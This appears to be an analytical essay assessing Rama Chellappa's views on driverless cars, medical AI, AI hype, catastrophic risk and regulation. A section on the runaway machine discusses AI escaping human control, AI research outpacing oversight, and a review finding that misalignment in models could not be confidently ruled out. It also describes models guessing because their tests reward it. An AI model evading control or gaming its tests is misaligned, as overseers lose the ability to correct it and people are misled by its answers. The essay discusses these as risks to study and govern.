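So there is now much less reason to doubt that driverless cars can handle mixed traffic, at least on city streets. There is still some reason to doubt that they can drive anywhere, because they work in the places their makers have prepared for, though there are now many of those.

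### The lamp post and the cat

Chellappa complained to Parton that thousands of people die on the roads every year, yet everyone is shocked when an autonomous car hits a lamp post. He first gave the example of a car hitting a cat, but withdrew it because he likes animals. In October 2025 a Waymo car killed KitKat, a popular shop cat in San Francisco. Neighbours built a shrine, and a city supervisor called for letting local voters decide whether to allow driverless cars.

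His complaint is fair when it is about cats and lamp posts. But some automated crashes deserve more attention than ordinary ones because thousands of cars may share the same fault, as with copies of biased software. A single update can also fix the fault in all of them, which isn't possible with human drivers.

### A thousand AIs for medicine

Chellappa thinks that medicine will need more than one AI, just as no hospital has one doctor for everything. He suggested a thousand to Parton but admitted that he simply liked the number. Each disease has its own domain knowledge, kinds of data and way of reaching a diagnosis, and a method that works for one cancer may fail for another. Some data, such as pulse and blood pressure, are common to all diseases.

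His pathology example shows that even a specialised system can be too narrow. A network that has learned to associate a certain shade of purple with tumours may find cancer in healthy tissue if another laboratory's dyes produce that shade. In 2021 Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to find tumours in small patches of lymph node tissue from three hospitals. It correctly classified 93% of new patches from those hospitals but only 70% from a different one, where guessing would have scored 50%.

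Larger models haven't removed the problem. In 2025, Edwin de Jong and colleagues examined ten general pathology models and found only one whose output reflected the biology of the tissue more strongly than the hospital it came from. In March 2025, Chellappa still listed domain shift among AI's vulnerabilities in the abstract for the University of Arizona's *Trustworthy AI Systems for Computer Vision and Medicine*.

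### The sepsis alarm

The book's second chapter describes work by Chellappa's colleague Suchi Saria on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors must treat quickly but can easily miss. Her group at Johns Hopkins developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which monitors patients' records and alerts staff when it finds signs of sepsis.

The main study, at five hospitals, compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert got a later response or none. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower with prompt confirmation (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), or 18.7% lower in relative terms, after adjustment for other differences. If the prompt response caused the difference, it saved about one life for every 30 patients who received it.

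*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, points out that the TREWS study didn't randomise clinicians' responses. Staff may confirm an alert sooner on a quiet ward or when the case is obvious. Both groups also had TREWS, so the study compared fast and slow responses and can't show how patients would have fared without the system. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a trial, which makes it sound stronger than it is.

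A widely used rival sepsis alarm, sold by the hospital-records company Epic, performed much worse. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. One reason was that it had learned from doctors' suspicions. Hopkins Bloomberg Public Health's *Rooting Out AI's Biases* explains that the model treated antibiotics as a sign of coming sepsis, although doctors give them because they already suspect it.

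Moving a good system to another hospital is also difficult. *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock* (Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to use TREWScore, an earlier score for septic shock, in a Dutch hospital. The researchers ran into differences in the patients, the data that the score needs and the definition of the outcome. Saria similarly says in NEJM AI's *Dr. Suchi Saria on Building AI That Changes Care* that good results on old records are only a start.

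### Patient, doctor and machine

Chellappa expects AI to turn the consultation into a "triplet" of patient, doctor and machine. Patients used to trust the doctor's training, but now they may ask about the "little box" that also gives an opinion, although it never went to medical school. He compared it to the mathematician's companion in *A Beautiful Mind*, a slightly awkward choice because that companion is a hallucination. He wants the machine to be trusted enough that the doctor can cite it as a confirming opinion, but he says less about what a patient should think when the two disagree.

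Doctors seem able to develop that trust. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* draws on interviews with 20 clinicians who used TREWS at a community hospital. Most didn't understand machine learning in depth, but they came to trust the system through experience, expert endorsement and the freedom to disagree with it. Patients may be harder to persuade. In a 2025 experiment with 1,276 American adults, Moritz Reis and colleagues found that people rated doctors as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic when an advertisement said the doctors used AI.

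Chellappa's larger hope is a machine that follows a patient's whole record from birth to death. It would detect slow trends that a doctor can't remember over eight years, or that a tetanus booster is due. He told Hopkins Bloomberg Public Health that it would run in the office, "just constantly churning" in the background.

This hope is hard to reconcile with his thousand specialised systems. If they all checked a healthy patient, and each had a 1% false alarm rate, they would raise ten false alarms on average. A person or a more general system would have to decide which alarms deserve attention.

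Records are also incomplete in ways that harm some patients. The magazine describes an algorithm from the company Optum that used past spending to measure medical need. Because less had been spent on Black patients, the algorithm gave them lower scores than equally sick white patients, and by one estimate it cut the extra care they received by more than half. The researchers who discovered this later worked with the company to reduce the bias by 84%, which supports Chellappa's view that bias is mostly fixable, though they first had to notice that the algorithm was predicting spending rather than need.

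### Counting devices and testing them

Chellappa told Ivey in late 2022 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved at least 120 or so medical procedures based on AI, and in July 2023 he put the number at nearly 150. The FDA's own list had 521 devices on both occasions and reached 1,247 in July 2025. He may have been remembering an older count. A 2021 review by Eric Wu and colleagues covered 130 devices from 2015 to 2020 and found that the FDA's public summaries for 126 of them described only tests on existing data.

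Breast screening now has much better evidence. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each image for risk. One radiologist read the lower-risk images and two read the rest, with the AI's marks to help them. Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026:

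| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

False alarms were no more common with AI. The 12% fall in cancers between screenings was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to show that AI did no worse on this measure, and it showed this. Earlier results showed that AI cut the reading workload by 44%. A radiologist still decided whether to call a woman back, as Chellappa would want, but the AI determined how many radiologists read each scan. The trial took place in one country with one AI product, so his warning about domain shift applies to hospitals elsewhere.

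### One model or a thousand?

In July 2023 Chellappa described ChatGPT and similar models as experimental in medicine. These general-purpose models have since become the most serious challenge to his argument for specialised systems. In 2025 Microsoft researchers tested one of them, OpenAI's o3, on 304 difficult published cases in which it had to ask questions and order tests. It diagnosed about 79% correctly, compared with 20% for practising doctors, though the doctors had to work without reference books or colleagues.

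General models have also helped in real clinics. A 2025 study of 39,849 visits to Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi found that clinicians whose software used an OpenAI model to check their work made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study found no clear difference in patient outcomes.

General-purpose models started further behind on medical images. In September 2025, GPT-5 scored 30% on 50 hard radiology cases, while trainee radiologists scored 45% and qualified radiologists 83%. Two months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 51%. Today's models are a year newer, so it would be rash to assume that medical images will always need specialised systems.

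A chatbot that performs well alone may not help the people who use it. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 members of the British public to assess medical scenarios. Chatbots working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used whatever other sources they liked. The participants often left out important details or missed the right suggestion when the chatbot made it.

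Chellappa's case for building a thousand separate models is therefore weaker than it was in 2022. But his case for treating each medical use separately is still good, because a model that diagnoses written cases well may miss sepsis on a ward or misread another laboratory's slides. A hospital that used one model for a thousand purposes would need to test it for each one.

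## AI hype, catastrophic risk and regulation

In July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's public release, Chellappa described it as experimental in medicine. People were already making enormous claims about it. He answered questions about ChatGPT as calmly as questions about runaway machines and new laws.

### Winters and springs

Historians usually count two AI winters. The first came in the 1970s, after a report by the mathematician James Lighthill persuaded the British government to cut funding and American military sponsors lost patience. The second began in the late 1980s, when companies found that rule-based programs like MYCIN were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their rules didn't cover. Chellappa arrived at Purdue during the first winter, and he dates the current AI boom from about 2012, when data-driven methods took over.

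Chellappa is relaxed about hype. One Reddit user argued that current systems were only machine learning and asked whether marketers had abused the term AI. Chellappa didn't defend the marketers, and replied that designers can be "in the AI world again" once they combine domain knowledge with data. He seems to have agreed that the term was used a little too loosely. Another user, a researcher, complained that large language models were crowding out other work. Chellappa answered that some areas are always more glamorous than others, and that research with tangible benefits will eventually thrive.

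That rule is comforting but hard to test, because "eventually" has no date. Neural networks also fit it poorly, since the few researchers who kept working on them through long periods of little practical benefit produced the current boom. In 2023 the rule also seemed to favour the quieter research over chatbots, but the models behind chatbots have since produced tangible benefits too, such as fewer diagnostic errors in Nairobi's clinics.

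### The toddler and the cup

Chellappa told the Hub, the Johns Hopkins news site, that AI was in its "toddler phase", with weak reasoning and little common sense. He gave the example of a cup under a towel, which a person knows is there without seeing it. On Singularity Radio he suggested that evolution had given people much of this common sense, which lets them escape danger before they can explain why. He wrote on Reddit that computer vision programs recognise objects, people and even interactions but miss "the big picture".

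This was a fair description in early 2023, but the part about reasoning is now wrong. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The problem asks whether a fluid flow that starts smooth must stay smooth under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and proved that it doesn't have to, because a smooth outside force can drive the fluid's speed to infinity. A computer checked the proof. Live Science reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes where the method came from, but this dispute is about credit.

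The ARC-AGI-3 test comes closer to what Chellappa means by common sense. It puts players in unfamiliar games without instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. The 100% should be treated with some caution because the setup was adapted, but the scores on the standard setup are also far above 1%.

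The cup example is now doubtful too. Psychologists test babies by showing them impossible events, which babies tend to look at for longer. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues ran a similar test on a model that Meta had trained to predict missing parts of videos. They showed it pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible (such as an object disappearing while hidden), and measured how far each clip departed from the model's predictions. The impossible clip produced the larger error in 98% of pairs in one collection, but in only 62% in another. Guessing would give 50%, and models that reason in text stayed closer to that level on such tests.

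Part of the toddler claim still holds. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a November 2026 essay by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because a program can reject every faulty proof, whereas doctors have no comparable way to find out at once that a treatment plan has overlooked something. But AI's unevenness no longer resembles a toddler's, because AI is now better at fluid dynamics than at finding cups.

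### A friend with some flaws

Chellappa's main worry about ChatGPT was that it invents facts, which he compared on Reddit to "having a friend with some flaws". The comparison is too generous to chatbots, because people learn over years which of a friend's stories to doubt, while a chatbot's false statements look just like its true ones.

Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues suggested in 2025 that models guess when uncertain because developers' tests reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so training for high scores favours guessing. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and "I don't know" would score higher.

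This suggests that developers can reduce the problem, as Chellappa would expect, but that it won't disappear just because models become more capable. His advice to trust but verify is still good for people who can check the chatbot's answer, but less useful for those who asked it because they had no other way to find out.

### The runaway machine

In the Hub interview, Chellappa described the idea of an AI escaping human control as mostly Hollywood. He granted that serious researchers find the idea credible, but said he saw no such danger in the technologies then known. Months later, when a Reddit user asked about alignment and AGI safety, he replied that he was "not qualified to comment on ai alignment" and that researchers were nowhere near AGI.

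Chellappa made separate claims about his own expertise, about when AGI might arrive and about the danger from the systems of 2023. Any of them could be right while the others are wrong, so together they are weaker than an expert's dismissal of catastrophic risk.

Chellappa is, if anything, too modest about his expertise. Alignment researchers want to know what a network has learned that its makers did not intend, and his laboratory measured how much face descriptors reveal about age and sex. That is a small part of the problem, and face recognition networks don't make plans. Still, anyone who accepts his modest account of his expertise can't also treat "mostly Hollywood" as an authoritative finding.

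His claim about timing is harder to assess because "nowhere near" could mean ten years or fifty. He told Parton that general intelligence would require very good performance "under all circumstances". People don't meet that standard either. A driver from Indiana, for example, would struggle in Mumbai. He considers AGI a good goal because researchers who aim for it will make useful things on the way, but he calls himself a pragmatist who has to build algorithms. He was right that AGI didn't exist in July 2023. If he meant that it was many decades away, the results of 2026 make that much harder to believe.

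The claim about danger concerned known technologies, so it would need revisiting as new ones appeared. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that AI is now "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". He rejects the idea that AI has a fixed probability of causing disaster: "Whether we lose control of a model depends on how carefully it is trained", on how well its makers can see inside it, and on whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he wants companies to "slow down enough" to proceed safely. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that the purpose was to let risk prevention keep up with capabilities.

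Employees of the leading companies had made a related argument in July in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, warn that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, but they do not ask for a slowdown now.

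Chellappa's reasons don't rebut this argument. He says AI lacks common sense and AGI is far off, but a system that could speed up AI research or break into computers might be dangerous even if it still failed at ordinary tasks. He does worry about misuse. When someone on Reddit asked whether AI might change geopolitics as the atomic bomb had, he said it was too early to tell and that people could misuse it.

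Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take a position between Chellappa's and Amodei's. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they don't assume that it will end in superintelligence, and they think how fast people and organisations change will limit how fast AI affects the world. They therefore want institutional reform, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence. Their position suits Chellappa's temperament, though they call for much more preparation than he did in 2023.

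The best recent evidence on AI's present danger partly supports Chellappa. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and, to a lesser extent, because of safeguards and alignment training. But METR also judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Chellappa's reassurance in 2023 also depended on what the technology could not yet do, so it becomes less reliable as capabilities grow, and nobody can be sure of noticing when it no longer holds.

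There is no known record of Chellappa signing a public statement on AI risk. In 2023, he could have signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, or a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Pacing the Frontier* was a statement by company employees, so his absence from it is not evidence of his views. Many researchers never sign such statements, so the lack of a signature is weak evidence of his opinion.

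### Rules for each sector

Chellappa likes to recall that people once feared the steam engine would stop cows giving milk. He uses the example to calm people, but some fears of steam were well founded. Steamboat boilers exploded and killed many passengers, and in 1852 the US Congress created a system of inspectors to test the boilers. Chellappa also wants rules for any AI that affects people's daily lives, and the history of steam supports that position more than it supports his reassurance.

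He told Parton that medical AI should be evaluated as rigorously as the FDA evaluates medicines, and that someone should certify that cars are safe, including when an attacker tries to fool them. He said the government also needs staff who can judge such systems, so that if a company tells the Navy its product is intelligent and will do certain things, someone there can check before approving it. He thought health agencies and the Defense Department both had trouble finding such people.

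These rules should differ between sectors. Chellappa asked Parton how anyone would define a general requirement that AI "should work everywhere". Developers who had to meet it would make a product so simple that users would lose most of its benefit. He is right about that requirement, though few people propose it. A regulator can set one general duty, such as reporting serious accidents, without demanding equal performance in Phoenix and Hong Kong.

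His regulatory models are also less strict in practice than he implies. The FDA has cleared many AI devices without the kind of trials it expects for new drugs. The American government relies on manufacturers to certify that a new car meets federal safety standards, though it can test the car later and order a recall. European authorities approve the safety of each type of car in advance, which is closer to what he seems to want.

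### Boeing's certificates

Parton had studied a bug in a form for radiation doses. If a user highlighted and deleted the old number, the software kept it and added the new digits, so a patient due 30 units could receive 3,030. Parton said that engineers need approval to build a bridge, but programmers can write medical software without a licence.

Chellappa answered with the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. One crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total, after software responding to a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. He recalled that the Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing produce its own certifications and said people had to ask whether this was right. He also saw the case as an example of accountability working, because the authorities grounded the aircraft, and Boeing "took a big, big hit" and fixed the fault.

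This kind of accountability begins after people have died. In a 2020 report, a US House committee blamed the deaths on both Boeing's design and the FAA's weak oversight, including its reliance on Boeing employees to do some of its certification work. In January 2024, a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing. The example therefore supports independent checks beforehand more strongly than Chellappa's account suggests.

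Dave Karpf (2026) raises the same question about AI in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asking whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Amodei's company is winning the race Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's proposals do include outsiders. He wants legislation to require risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators embedded in the companies, along with limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Embedded evaluators would reverse the Boeing arrangement, in which company employees acted for the regulator. They could still become too friendly with the people they work beside, so it matters who pays them and who can dismiss them.

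### Senator Sydnor's group

Chellappa has some experience with lawmaking. He told AI Decodes the System that he had served on a face recognition committee set up by Maryland state senator Charles Sydnor. Its members included police chiefs, people from the American Civil Liberties Union and representatives of the state's attorneys.

In 2021 Sydnor proposed a bill to create an official task force on face recognition and privacy. When the bill failed, he invited the intended members to work with him anyway. The resulting group of fourteen people met online more than ten times in a little over five months, according to *Testimony Regarding SB 762* (2022), in which Sydnor presented the result to a Senate committee. He feared that police would use the vast number of photographs online for a "fishing expedition".

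The group's bill limited face recognition to certain serious crimes and to databases of mugshots and motor vehicle photographs. A match could not be the only basis for probable cause, the standard police must meet for an arrest. The state's public safety department would choose a single vendor, which would have to let others test its software for differences in accuracy between groups of people, as Chellappa's laboratory had tested its own. The department had a representative in the group, but the Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2022) lists a submission from the department opposing the bill, while the state's criminal defence lawyers supported it.

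The bill failed. Chellappa told Ivey that one reason was disagreement over whether to allow audits of how police use the technology. The bill had required audits from the start, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2022). Sydnor tried again in 2023. The House of Delegates passed an amended version by 121 votes to 9, but it did not become law. The House vote is the last step shown in the Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Procedure*.

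In April 2024 both chambers passed a new version unanimously, according to the Security Industry Association's *Maryland Set to Enact Nation's Strongest Regulations for Law Enforcement Use* (2024). The governor signed it on 16 May, and it took effect on 1 October. The Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Procedure* (2024) bars police from identifying people in live video or running a sketch through the software. A trained person must verify each match independently before investigators use it, and prosecutors must tell defendants about the search.

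The law settled the argument over audits with a compromise. Each police agency must audit itself every year and keep the results for at least three years. It has to show them on request to prosecutors, the attorney general or the public defender, but not to the public. The public gets an annual report of searches and matches. Anyone can sue an agency to make it comply.

These audits check whether police followed the rules. Chellappa had asked Ivey for an account of how developers collected their data and tested the algorithm, which the audits don't cover. The final law dropped the requirement for vendors to allow accuracy tests, which was the part closest to his own research. A police force could pass every audit while using software that makes twice as many mistakes with one group as with another.

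The annual reports may not reveal this either. Montgomery County's report for 2025 lists the age, gender and race of people connected to its searches, but the race is often "unknown". The model policy that state police wrote for other agencies also disappointed the ACLU, whose lawyer Nathan Wessler called it a "book report on state law" in an interview with Government Technology. The industry complained that the law goes too far. In *Nation's Strongest Regulations for Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), the Security Industry Association objects to the list of permitted crimes because detectives will compare faces by eye when a crime isn't on it, with more room for human bias. A law that required accuracy tests would have helped to answer Chellappa's question here, "What are you comparing with?"

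### Rights and performance

At the Baltimore panel in March 2023, Marc Rotenberg described a European Union Court of Justice case about software that screens air travellers for possible terrorists. The court allowed screening by criteria people had set in advance. Rotenberg said the court would have forbidden the system if it had learned on its own that passengers from certain countries or those who paid cash were riskier.

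This is close to Chellappa's distinction between domain knowledge and data-driven AI, but the concern is different. Chellappa wants both because he expects them to produce more accurate decisions. In its 2022 judgment, the court reasoned that travellers might be unable to find out why a self-learning program had selected them, and so could not properly challenge the decision in court. Better accuracy wouldn't remove that objection. The Maryland law addresses accuracy by having a trained reviewer catch errors, but its ban on live identification would apply even to a system that made none.

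Baltimore Fishbowl reports that Chellappa and Rotenberg agreed that people can, will and should keep control of AI. They also broadly agreed that nobody should use the word "learning" of computers, which is surprising because the panel included a machine learning researcher. When Ignatius asked about machine consciousness, Chellappa said that AI had not reached it yet. He was more worried about the gap in education between the coasts and the middle of the country. Rotenberg's centre foresees either an open society that manages AI or a closed one that AI largely manages, and Rotenberg was less certain than the consensus implies about which it would be. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by employees three years later, said that the world still lacked the tools to control the pace of AI development.

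### Models that belong to no sector

Sector rules work well when a product has one purpose. A sepsis alarm falls under the FDA, and a robotaxi falls under the road safety agency. But a general-purpose model may answer a medical question, draft a contract and look for flaws in a bank's software. The FDA's authority depends largely on how a manufacturer intends its product to be used, so a company that sells a general assistant may never have to submit it for medical review, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

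One answer is to regulate each use, for example by requiring a hospital to test an AI assistant before relying on it. This approach follows naturally from Chellappa's view, and it covers many ordinary harms. It doesn't cover a person who uses a model at home to plan a cyberattack, or a model that causes damage inside the company developing it, before any sector has adopted it. Someone has to examine the model itself for those dangers. The European Union's AI Act combines the two approaches, with rules for particular high-risk uses and separate duties for makers of general-purpose models.

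The publication Transformer reported that, by 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department for the most advanced AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law. Such a regulator could work alongside the FDA and the road safety agency. It would also need to hire people who understand the systems well enough to reject one, a problem Chellappa described to Parton in 2022.
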